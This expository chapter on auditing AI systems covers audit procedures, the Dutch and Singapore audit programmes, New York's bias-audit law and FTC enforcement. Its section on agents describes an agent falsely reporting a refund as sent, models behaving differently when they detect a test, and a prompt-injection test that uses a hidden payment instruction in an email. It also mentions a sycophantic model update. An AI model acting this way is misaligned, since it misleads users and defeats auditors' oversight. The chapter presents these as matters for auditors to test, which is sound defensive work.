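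The auditor then traces the complaint to find out when it reached a person, who that was, and whether that person could overturn the decision. The auditor can check that person's situation against Srivastava's list of what people need in order to intervene: information, time, competence, authority and independence. A clerk who sees only the chatbot's summary lacks enough information, and if the clerk has three minutes for each complaint, time is probably short as well.

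Suppose the clerk repaid the customer on 9 March and the company closed the case, as many would. The auditor should still ask whether anyone told the named manager, whether the supplier corrected how the chatbot counts days, and what happened to other customers who were wrongly refused. If the auditor finds 64 others in the log with the same wrong refusal, and none has received any money, the company still hasn't dealt with its mistake, even though the appeal worked for one person.

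Tracing one complaint can reveal a break in the process but can't show that breaks are rare. If the company loses 10% of complaints, a single trace will miss the problem 90% of the time, while 30 traces will find at least one lost complaint about 96% of the time. Traces also leave out people who gave up before complaining. To cover them, the auditor can pose as a customer, ask the chatbot for a human agent, and measure how long a decision takes.

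The drill for stopping the system should take place at an inconvenient time, such as a Saturday evening. The auditor asks the deputy on duty to switch off automatic refunds and records how long it takes until the last one goes out. At 120 requests an hour, a 45-minute delay would mean the chatbot made about 90 more decisions after someone noticed a fault.

### What the logs can and can't prove

Ordinary logs may not be enough for an audit. Foalem and colleagues found that developers often record technical measures, such as a model's average error, but not measures of fairness, privacy or explanation. They proposed a list of what to log and asked practitioners about it, but only 22 of those invited (0.8%) replied.

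Trusting a log entry with a version number also means trusting whoever wrote the logging software. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, point out that Volkswagen programmed cars to behave differently during emissions tests, and a company could do the same with AI. They propose zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods that can show that an approved model produced a particular answer without revealing the model or the customer's data. They consider full proofs suitable for occasional checks on request, and tested their system on fairly small models. Such a proof would have confirmed that the approved chatbot refused the refund for the lamp, but not that the refusal was right.

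Logging also conflicts with privacy, because the details that let an auditor reconstruct a decision are often personal. If the retailer deleted conversations after 30 days but gave customers 60 days to appeal, some would appeal decisions that nobody could reconstruct. The 90-day limit leaves 30 days to handle an appeal made on day 60. The retailer can reduce the privacy risk by letting only appeal handlers open the full conversations and by logging each access.

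## Gathering evidence, reaching a finding and repeating the audit

Besides running individual tests like these, the auditor has to decide what to examine first, how far to trust the company's own information, and how to combine a dozen findings into one conclusion.

### The order of work

The best-known procedure comes from *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues published in 2020. They wrote it mainly for internal auditors who examine a product before its release, and borrowed from industries with a longer history of audits, such as aerospace and medical devices. The framework's five stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An outside auditor does much the same work but needs a formal step for the company to reply.

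| Step | What the auditor does for the refund chatbot | Stage in Raji's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Fixes the version, the uses, the criteria and the conclusion the retailer needs | Scoping |
| Document review | Reads the impact assessment, test logs, contracts and complaints, and lists what is missing | Artifact collection |
| Interviews | Asks developers, managers and complaint handlers how the work is really done | Mapping |
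| Testing | Runs the agreed tests and the switch-off drill | Testing |
| Draft findings | Compares the evidence with each criterion | Reflection |
| Auditee's response | Gives the supplier two weeks to correct errors of fact | None |
| Report | States the findings, the conclusion and their limits | Reflection |

Raji and colleagues put the interviews before the documents, but an auditor who reads the documents first can ask better questions, such as why the test log stops in March. Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documentation as slow and optional, so the documents may be thin. An auditor shouldn't ask the team to write missing documents during the audit, because an impact assessment written that week can't have influenced the design.

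Interviewing people separately helps. If the manager says that the deputy can stop refunds on a Saturday, but the deputy has never heard of the switch that stops them, the auditor has found a discrepancy that neither interview would have revealed alone.

Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors but no undue influence over the conclusions. To apply this to the draft report, the supplier can reply in writing and attach evidence, and the auditor can list every change between the draft and the final report. If the supplier fixes a fault during the two-week response period, the original finding should stay, with a dated note about the repair.

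In Raji's framework, the auditors and engineers finish by planning together how to reduce the risks they found. That suits an internal audit, which is meant to improve the product before anyone uses it. But an outside auditor who helps design the fixes will later have to judge their own work.

### What each kind of access can settle

| Access | Criteria it can settle | Criteria it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
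| An ordinary customer's account | Whether the chatbot decides invented requests correctly, and whether a customer can reach a person | How often it is wrong on real requests, and what happens to the data |
| Company records, logs and staff | The error rate on real requests, the handling of complaints, deletion, and who approved the release | Whether the model has memorised training data |
| The model's internals and training data | How much a membership test can reveal about the training conversations | Whether anyone acts on complaints |

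For the refund chatbot, the auditor could settle more of the criteria with the company's records than with access to the model's internals, even though people sometimes treat that access as the deepest kind. The auditor should list the access each criterion needs and put the list in the contract.

Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to protect companies' legitimate secrets during an audit. Part of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise material that the company can't share directly. A summary is weaker evidence than the original because the auditor has to trust whoever set up the summarising system.

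An auditor who tests a special copy of the product should also send some of the same requests through an ordinary account. If the answers from the copy and the account differ more than answers from two runs on the copy, the copy may not be the product customers use.

### Who picks the cases and who pays

Suppose the chatbot handled 10,000 refund requests last month. It got 0.5% of the 9,000 plain text requests wrong and 8% of the 1,000 requests with photos, which is 125 mistakes, or 1.25%. A supplier that provides only text requests for the test can truthfully report an error rate of 0.5%, which meets the 1% limit. The auditor should therefore draw the cases from the complete log. The supplier's staff can suggest extra cases, because they often know where the product is weak, but the auditor should report those results separately.

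The supplier also shouldn't see the final test cases in advance. It could adjust the chatbot to them, perhaps with good intentions, and the test would no longer show much about how the chatbot handles other requests.

In most private audits, the organization being audited chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor known to be strict may lose clients. How auditors are paid seems to matter, since pollution auditors in India reported more accurately when a central fund paid them and assigned them to factories. Brundage and colleagues call for research into other ways of paying, standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and the AI industry.

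A retailer can hire the auditor itself and recover the cost through the price it pays the supplier. If the supplier has to pay, the contract should at least fix the fee before the work starts, require that the report go to the retailer and the supplier at the same time, and require the supplier to explain in writing if it dismisses the auditor early.

### Assurance levels

Two audits can both reach a finding of "met" but deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference in audits of the companies that build the most capable models.

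| Level | What the evidence looks like | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly judges one system | The best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for such companies |
| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | The near-term goal for the leading developers |
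| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still less on trust and covers all the relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The evidence is strong enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The level describes confidence in the findings, not the quality of the product. One company's failure in an AAL-2 audit would be more reliable information than another company's pass at AAL-1.

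The proposal also widens what the auditor examines, because a test of one released product can't show that the company is safe. Harm can come from a model that the company uses only internally, from stolen model files or from poor decisions by managers.

AAL-2 is only halfway up the scale, but it may be the best audit available for the next few years because the levels above it still need research. The scale isn't meant for a refund chatbot, but the retailer's auditor can use the same idea and list what they took on trust, such as that the log was complete, that the supplier's list of training data was accurate, and that the test copy matched the live product. A reader who doubts one of these assumptions can then see which findings depend on it.

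### One verdict from many findings

Suppose the chatbot meets nine of ten criteria. The tenth is that a customer must never see another customer's address, and the auditor has just read a stranger's address in the chat. An average would hide this failure, as with the VCIO grades, because the chatbot would score 90%. Even if the tenth criterion had three times the weight of each of the others, the chatbot would score 75% and still pass if the pass mark were 70%.

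Requiring a pass on every criterion avoids this problem but makes a good product more likely to fail the audit. Suppose each criterion has its own statistical test, and a product that meets a criterion has an 80% chance of passing its test. If the results are independent, a product that meets all ten criteria will pass all ten tests only about 11% of the time (0.8^10). To have an 80% chance overall, it would need about a 98% chance on each test, which would require much larger samples.

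A workable rule is to name a few critical criteria before testing starts, give them the largest tests, and allow no overall pass unless the product meets all of them. If the finding on any critical criterion is undetermined, the overall verdict is undetermined too. For the remaining criteria, the report can list each finding without adding them up. A one-sentence summary for the board should mention the worst result, as in "The chatbot meets nine of ten criteria but shows customers other people's addresses."

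### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) independently checks the national government's finances and performance. In May 2022 it published *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), an audit of nine algorithms that public bodies were using. There is a short English version, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Seven of the algorithms were technically simple, such as decision trees and programs that match records, so much of the audit covered ordinary software, but the procedure also works for AI.

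The government had no common set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court had written one in 2021 from existing laws, guidelines and standards. The set has 63 questions: 8 on governance, 24 on the model and data, 15 on privacy and 16 on IT management. The Court linked many of them to ethical principles. One question linked to fairness, for example, is whether the data are free of unwanted bias. Most of the questions lead to process criteria, and they set no maximum error rates.

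The Court chose algorithms with large effects on people and a high risk of improper use, so the results can't show how common the faults are across government. It asked each organisation to explain and document how it limited every risk. At least two auditors assessed the answers, the documents and what they had observed during interviews, and the whole team then compared the ratings for all nine algorithms. The method did not include measuring how often the algorithms were wrong.

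The organisations could respond to the assessments before the Court finalised them. Even after that, the draft report stated that the agency for identity data had no public privacy policy. The agency showed that it had one, and the Court deleted the passage.

The auditors judged each measure effective, partly effective or ineffective, then rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective measure meant a high risk unless the context or another measure justified a lower rating. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high for even one key element, so a good privacy policy couldn't make up for poor control over who could change the code.

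| Algorithm | Result | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Medical fitness to drive | Met | The organisation had limited the key risks |
| Matching traffic fines to owners of vehicles | Met | The same, including written agreements with the supplier of the data |
| Signals to municipalities about welfare payments | Met | The organisation had limited the key risks |
| Business support during COVID-19 | Not fully met | Weak IT management |
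| Housing benefit | Not fully met | Weak IT management |
| State pensions | Not fully met | Weak IT management |
| Police forecasts of where crime will occur | Not fully met | Several, including no bias checks and no privacy impact assessment |
| Search for earlier registrations of migrants | Not fully met | Poor agreements with the contractor, and no proof that its IT controls worked |
| Quality of passport photos | Not fully met | The agency couldn't see how its contractor's software worked |

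The most common fault was in access control. Six of the nine organisations couldn't show that only the right staff could access the algorithm and its data or change the algorithm. An audit team of only AI specialists could easily miss this fault because it has little to do with algorithms themselves.

The passport case shows how a contract can block an audit. The agency had outsourced the software without clear agreements, so it could not check whether the software still worked properly or which features it used. The Court therefore could not rule out that the software rejected photos of some groups more often than others.

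### What the Dutch verdicts left out

A pass meant that an organisation had limited the risks in the framework, not that its algorithm gave correct results. One algorithm that passed sends municipalities signals about welfare payments. In its written answers to the lower house of parliament that October, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (Tweede Kamer, 2022), the government said it had no figures on how often municipalities acted on these signals or whether the signals were right. The driving-licence agency, by contrast, regularly checked samples of its algorithm's decisions and reported no faults.

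The police case led to a dispute over how to combine findings. Members of parliament took the Court's chart to mean that the crime-forecasting system, CAS, met none of the requirements. The government replied that the Court had rated 23 of the police's measures as fully effective. Both statements can be true, because the chart covered only 12 key elements and used one colour for medium and high risk. The 23 effective measures don't change the verdict, since one serious gap was enough to fail. But separate colours would have shown readers how serious each gap was.

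The government also argued that most of the police's weaker ratings concerned measures they had taken but not recorded well enough. An auditor can't accept a measure without evidence, but failing to show that a measure was taken is a different finding from not taking it, and requires a different fix. Another objection was that the Court had applied general data-protection law to the police, who have their own privacy law. The parties could have settled that during scoping.

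The state secretary for digital affairs accepted the audit and asked the ministries' own information and privacy officers whether the six algorithms could stay in use while the organisations fixed the faults. She concluded from their answers that the algorithms could. The Court called the responses of the police and the migration department worrying. The department questioned how a simple search tool could be biased but promised an impact analysis.

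CAS stayed in use for another three and a half years. *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, its entry in the government's Algorithm Register, dates the withdrawal to December 2025 and attributes it to one of the police's own regular evaluations, so it isn't clear what part the audit played. The withdrawal attracted little attention. In *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)*, van Weel (2026) had to answer questions as justice minister about a newspaper report that the police had dropped the system quietly.

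The Court has continued to audit algorithms, about three a year according to a government letter, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Tweede Kamer, 2025). That is few compared with the number in use. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reported that the Court had counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested, and that about half had not been properly assessed for dangers.

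In 2026 the Court audited the police again in *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* (Algemene Rekenkamer), using the same framework to check 48 risks of iTrechter, which searches data from number-plate cameras for patterns that may indicate crime. The police fully or partly controlled most of the risks. A public prosecutor has to approve each search profile, and no profile may run for more than a year. But the police had not carried out the privacy impact assessment that the law required. For the profiles in the audit, nobody tracked what happened after a match, so the police could not say how many matches officers followed up or how many of those led to anything.

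The two audits covered different algorithms, so they don't measure whether CAS improved. Still, both found that a privacy assessment was missing. The chart in the 2026 report also gives medium and high risks separate ratings.

### What testers found hard in Singapore

The Dutch auditors worked mainly from documents and interviews, while Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot concentrated on testing. In 2025 the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation, which maintains the AI Verify software, paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The aim was to learn how to test generative AI products, not to certify them.

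The testers found it hard to decide what to test because the important risks depended on where and how each organisation used its product. Nobody had suitable test data ready, so the testers had to create realistic and awkward cases using both people and AI. They also found that they might not be able to tell why a product failed from its final outputs alone. For instance, if the refund chatbot gives a wrong answer, it may have retrieved an old policy, misread the right one or miscounted the days. A tester who can inspect the intermediate steps will find the cause sooner.

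The fourth difficulty was marking the answers. People are too slow to mark thousands of them, so testers used language models as judges, which need careful design and human checks. Like a human marker, the judge may make more mistakes than the product. Suppose the chatbot gets 20 of 2,000 decisions wrong. A judge that catches 80% of wrong decisions and wrongly flags 2% of right ones will flag about 56 decisions, of which only 16 are wrong. The chatbot's error rate will then appear to be 2.8% instead of 1%.

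People can review all 56 flags in an afternoon. The four mistakes the judge missed are harder to find because a random check of 200 unflagged decisions would miss all four about 65% of the time. Before relying on the judge, the auditor should test it on a separate set of decisions with known errors.

The organisations in the pilot volunteered, and probably cared more about testing than most. Others may find the same work harder.

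### Assistants without a fixed purpose

The refund chatbot only handles refunds, but staff can use a general-purpose assistant for anything from emails to legal questions. An auditor therefore can't draw a random sample of the assistant's "intended use", but can instead audit the uses that matter to one organisation.

Suppose a housing association gives its employees an AI assistant. In its logs, 70% of requests are for help with emails and 3% are for summaries of tenants' medical letters, which affect who gets an adapted flat. A random sample of 500 requests would contain about 15 of those summaries. If the assistant made a serious mistake in 10% of them, there would be about a 21% chance that the sample contained no such mistake. The auditor should therefore test each important use separately, as Microsoft does when it adds requirements for particular scenarios.

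The finding should then name the uses it covers, for example "met for summaries of medical letters in English", and make no claim about others. The association has to decide whether to forbid untested uses, block them or accept the risk. If it forbids them, someone has to check that staff follow the rule, because staff under pressure will try whatever works. The auditor should compare next year's logs with the original list of uses, because the logs may contain some that nobody had thought of.

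### Models that change under the product

Many suppliers build on a model from another company, which may replace it at any time. If possible, the supplier should lock the model version in its contract and test a new version before switching. Some model developers retire old versions, so this only delays the switch.

Regular small tests can catch a change that nobody announced. Suppose the retailer keeps 10,000 past refund requests whose correct outcomes people have already settled. Every night, software sends a random 300 of them to the chatbot and raises an alarm if six or more decisions are wrong. If the chatbot's usual error rate is 0.5%, a false alarm will occur about once in 230 nights. If an update raises the rate to 3%, the alarm will go off on the first night about 89% of the time. If the rate rises only to 1.5%, the chance of an alarm is 30% on the first night and about 91% within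 a week.

Such a test covers only what the old requests cover, so it won't detect that the new model answers worse in Polish if none of those requests are in Polish, or that the model has become easier to trick. The test also needs to record more than errors. Foalem and colleagues describe continuous auditing as an ongoing check of risks and controls, but they found that developers seldom log the fairness and privacy measures it would need.

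### Agents that act through tools

An agent takes actions as well as answering questions. For example, it might read a customer's email, look up the order, pay the refund and book a courier. Small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent has a 1% chance of a mistake at each of 20 steps and never corrects itself, about 18% of its tasks will contain a mistake.

The auditor should check what the agent did, not only its final message. An agent may write "Your refund is on its way" without having issued the refund. In a test copy of the payment system, the auditor can compare the balance before and after each task and look for side effects. An agent that pays the right refund after opening three other customers' files has completed the task but failed on privacy.

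Permissions need separate tests. The auditor can check that the payment system refuses refunds above the limit, and can also send the agent a customer email with a hidden instruction to pay the refund into a different account. If the agent follows the instruction, the limits outside the model determine how much damage the agent can do.

A test copy can never exactly match the product in use because, for example, no real courier arrives. Recent models also often infer that they may be in a test, so good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. The auditor can partly compensate by examining logs of real tasks and giving more weight to controls that would work even if the model misbehaved.

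### When a finding expires

Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. They combine thorough periodic audits of things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, with reviews after major events and automatic monitoring of things that change quickly, such as a product's settings.

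For the refund chatbot, the retailer and auditor could agree on these events in advance.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces or updates the model | The tests of reliability, fairness and resistance to tricks |
| The returns policy or the chatbot's instructions change | The reliability test for the affected rules |
| The chatbot gets a new tool, or its refund limit rises from €200 to €500 | The impact assessment, the permission tests and the switch-off drill |
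| The retailer adds a language, a country or a new kind of product | The scoping, and every test of the chatbot's answers for the new cases |
| A serious incident or a cluster of similar complaints occurs | The criterion concerned, with an explanation of why the audit missed the fault |
| The nightly test sets off an alarm | The full reliability test |
| The responsible manager leaves, or another company buys the supplier | The interviews, the drill and a few complaint traces |

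Most of these events call for only part of an audit, which keeps the cost tolerable. The supplier shouldn't be the only judge of whether an event has occurred. A change in the version number is a better trigger than the supplier's judgement, since nobody has to decide whether the change is important. Twelve edits to a chatbot's instructions may each be harmless but together make it very different from the one that was audited, so the audit's finding should have an end date even if none of the listed events happens.

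Setting the end date takes judgment. A year is a reasonable maximum for test results on a product like this one, while findings about how the supplier trains staff or handles complaints may stay valid longer. But if the model changes every month, an annual test covers the current version for only about one month of the year, and the retailer depends on the partial audits and the nightly test for the rest.

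The expiry terms belong next to the conclusion, where readers will see them. A finding might read, "This finding applies to version 4.2 of the chatbot, for refunds of up to €200 on requests in English. It expires on 1 December 2027, or earlier if the model, the refund limit or the returns policy changes."

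## What can follow from a failed audit

An auditor who finds that a product doesn't meet a criterion usually can't stop anyone from selling or using it, so any consequence depends on someone else acting on the finding. Often nobody is obliged to, as critics who call responsible-AI standards unenforceable point out. A failed audit can still harm a company in five ways, though the critics are right about a standard that exists only as a page on a company's website.

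| Route | Who can act | What triggers it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal release control | The managers who approve releases | The product misses a pass mark | Delay, change or withdraw the product |
| Contract | The customer | The supplier breaks a term of the contract | Withhold payment, claim damages or leave |
| Certificate | The certifier | The company doesn't correct a serious fault | Suspend or withdraw the certificate |
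| Consumer-protection law | A government agency or attorney general | A company misleads people about its product | Seek court orders and sometimes penalties |
| Direct regulation | A regulator | A company breaks a specific legal duty | Order changes or impose fines |

### Stopping a release

A company's own managers can act fastest, and they can act before the product harms anyone. But a release rule only catches faults that somebody has written a criterion for. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. It released the update anyway, because its automated tests and a trial with users looked good and it had no release test specifically for flattery. It began withdrawing the update three days later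 and said it would let concerns about behaviour block future releases even when test results looked good.

The managers who decide on a release often also have to meet the launch date. Before testing its chatbot, the retailer could therefore write down who decides what happens after a failed test and who has to sign any exception. An auditor can then count the exceptions. If managers released nine of the last ten products that failed, the pass mark has little effect on what gets released.

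### Contracts and certificates

A voluntary standard becomes binding between two companies when they write it into a contract. Microsoft, for example, blocks new purchase orders for suppliers that miss its compliance deadline. The retailer could allow at most 2% wrong answers on an agreed test, give the supplier 30 days to fix a failure, and reserve the right to end the contract without charge after 60 days. The Dutch agency that outsourced its passport-photo software had no clear terms of this kind.

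A contract mainly protects the companies that sign it. If the chatbot wrongly denies a customer a refund, the customer usually can't enforce the 2% limit. A small retailer may also have to accept whatever terms the supplier offers.

A company that loses its certificate can be shut out of tenders, but only if the certifier notices the fault. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier of medical devices, approved the quality system of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse and failed to notice that it was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Between 1998 and 2008 the certifier visited the company eight times, always with notice, and never inspected its business records or had the implants tested. French inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that such a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test products, although it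 had to act on evidence that a device might not comply.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier may not discover on its own that a product is faulty, so a customer who finds a serious fault in a certified supplier's chatbot should send the evidence to the certifier.

### New York's bias-audit law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, enforced since July 2023, is the best-documented attempt to require AI audits by law. It bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen applicants for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year.

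The auditor must calculate the impact ratio for men and women, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The employer must publish the ratios, the rates and the number of applicants in each group, along with the source of the data, the date of the audit and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify this and report the group's size and rate.

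Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their audit results, whether good or bad, but it sets no pass mark. The city's guidance confirms that employers don't have to take any particular action in response to the results, though laws against discrimination still apply. In one worked example from the city's rules, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. That figure is very uncertain because only 12 of the applicants are Asian women. But even with thousands of applicants, a ratio of 0.33 would not by itself make the tool illegal under this law.

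Comparing the shares of each group that score above the median can also miss an important difference among the top scorers. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 in each group score above the median, so the ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them come from one group and 4 from the other, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

An employer that breaks the law faces a fine of up to $500 for the first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Employers must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

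### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each, a few months after enforcement of the law began. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published a report. Most of the sampled employers hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may differ for warehouses or restaurants.

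These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. Some may not use automated tools, and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A tool is therefore covered if its score counts for 70% of the decision and a recruiter's rating for 30%, but not if those weights are reversed. Outsiders can't see the weights, so they can't tell whether a missing report is a violation. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

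They also contacted the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. Another used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs to comply with the law.

Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers with poor results kept them private, though the tools may also have been fair. In a companion study, auditors reported that many tools on the market fall below 0.8 and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Publishing a low ratio could help someone sue the employer for discrimination. Such a case can cost much more than the city's fines, which come to at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, so some employers may find it cheaper to break the law than to comply.

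Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected 116 audits for *Auditing the Audits* and found that 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. The gap between this and the 2.3% in the earlier sample is smaller than it looks, because the earlier figure is a share of ratios rather than audits. A full audit has 23 ratios, and if each had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of audits would include at least one.

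The published audits also had serious flaws. In 83% of them, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Under the extreme assumption that all these applicants belonged to whichever group was being checked, 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8. The share drops to 28% if they resemble the other applicants. Some audits used invented applicants with randomly generated scores, so they didn't measure how the tool treats real people. And 54% of audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the law requires.

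These problems arose partly because the law leaves so much to the auditor. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors largely decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor in the sample collected by Gerchick and colleagues declared that tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked demographic data on most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor declared a failure.

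### How the city enforced the law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of that enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the reviewers' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller to the hotline was told to complain to the employer.

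The department had also checked 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality, auditor independence and how the results were published. Nobody has ruled on these, so some may not be actual violations. Both reviews covered only companies that had published audits, so neither could have identified employers that should have published one and didn't.

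The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to train staff, track complaints and get technical help reviewing audits. It declined to research why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which carries out bias audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so the firm has an interest in how strictly the city judges such reports.

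Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had that power. The law's text supports the Comptroller on at least one point, because it lets the city's lawyers go to court over any violation without first receiving a complaint.

The department got a new commissioner in 2026, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research division, and urges companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). More staff could fix the misrouted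 calls and the weak reviews. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so even perfect enforcement would only make employers publish their ratios. Acting on a bad ratio would still require discrimination law.

The EU AI Act's duties cover the product itself and carry much larger fines, but the duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

### When a promise becomes a deceptive claim

Consumer-protection law can apply to companies that no AI law covers. American federal law bans deceptive business practices. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. A company that chooses to publish a promise about its AI can therefore face legal action if the promise is false.

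In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial-recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product had no gender or racial bias. IntelliVision had also advertised that it trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC said it had used images of about 100,000 people and created variants of those images. The company settled, and the FTC's order bars it from making claims about accuracy or bias without reliable testing. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found the detector 53% accurate on general text.

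Both companies had made specific claims. If the supplier of the retailer's chatbot advertised an error rate below 2% after an auditor had measured 3.8%, the audit report would be strong evidence against it. The same report would be much less useful if the supplier advertised only its "commitment to responsible AI", because nobody can measure a commitment. The vagueness that critics object to in the standards therefore also makes them harder to enforce, and companies that fear the FTC have an incentive to keep their promises vague. A buyer can counter that incentive by asking the supplier to state its error rate in writing.

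The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, and cited the Trump administration's AI policy. The Rytr case concerned what customers could do with the tool, not a false claim about its quality, so the cancellation doesn't mean that the FTC has stopped pursuing false claims like IntelliVision's.

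### The states' suits against OpenAI

American states have their own consumer-protection laws. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in a state court. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and has encouraged people to harm themselves or others. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing while the company undermined safety in pursuit of profit.

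The states suing OpenAI want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and award penalties and damages. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with parental controls and stronger safeguards. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it calls for policies that cover the whole AI industry rather than one company. Fortune notes that all the allegations may concern events before August. The states answer that the current version isn't clearly safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media has reported that some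 of the new teen protections don't work as intended.

No court has ruled on these allegations. To decide the claim about testing, a court would need to compare what OpenAI told the public with what its tests had covered and found. Internal audit records would help the states if they showed a failed test that a later advert ignored, but would help OpenAI if they showed that it found a fault, fixed it and described the remaining risk accurately. In August 2026 Meta settled similar claims about social media, brought by nearly every state, by agreeing to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram.

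Such suits could also discourage audits, because a company that doesn't test its product avoids the risk of embarrassing results. New York employers had the same reason to keep their impact ratios private. One remedy is to protect companies that look for their own faults, as a Texas law passed in 2025 does in some cases. A company can avoid liability under that law for a violation it discovers through its own testing, or through an internal review if it substantially follows NIST's risk framework or a similar one.

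### Promises that companies can withdraw

A company that wrote its own standard can also change it. In 2018, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. It removed both pledges in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead the technology's development, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security. The new principles still promise human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

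Human Rights Watch criticised the change, arguing that it showed why voluntary principles can't replace binding law. The change also makes Google harder to audit. An auditor could have checked whether Google was building a product whose main purpose was to injure people, which the old pledge ruled out. The new wording would let an auditor check whether Google had properly reviewed a weapons project, but it doesn't rule the project out.

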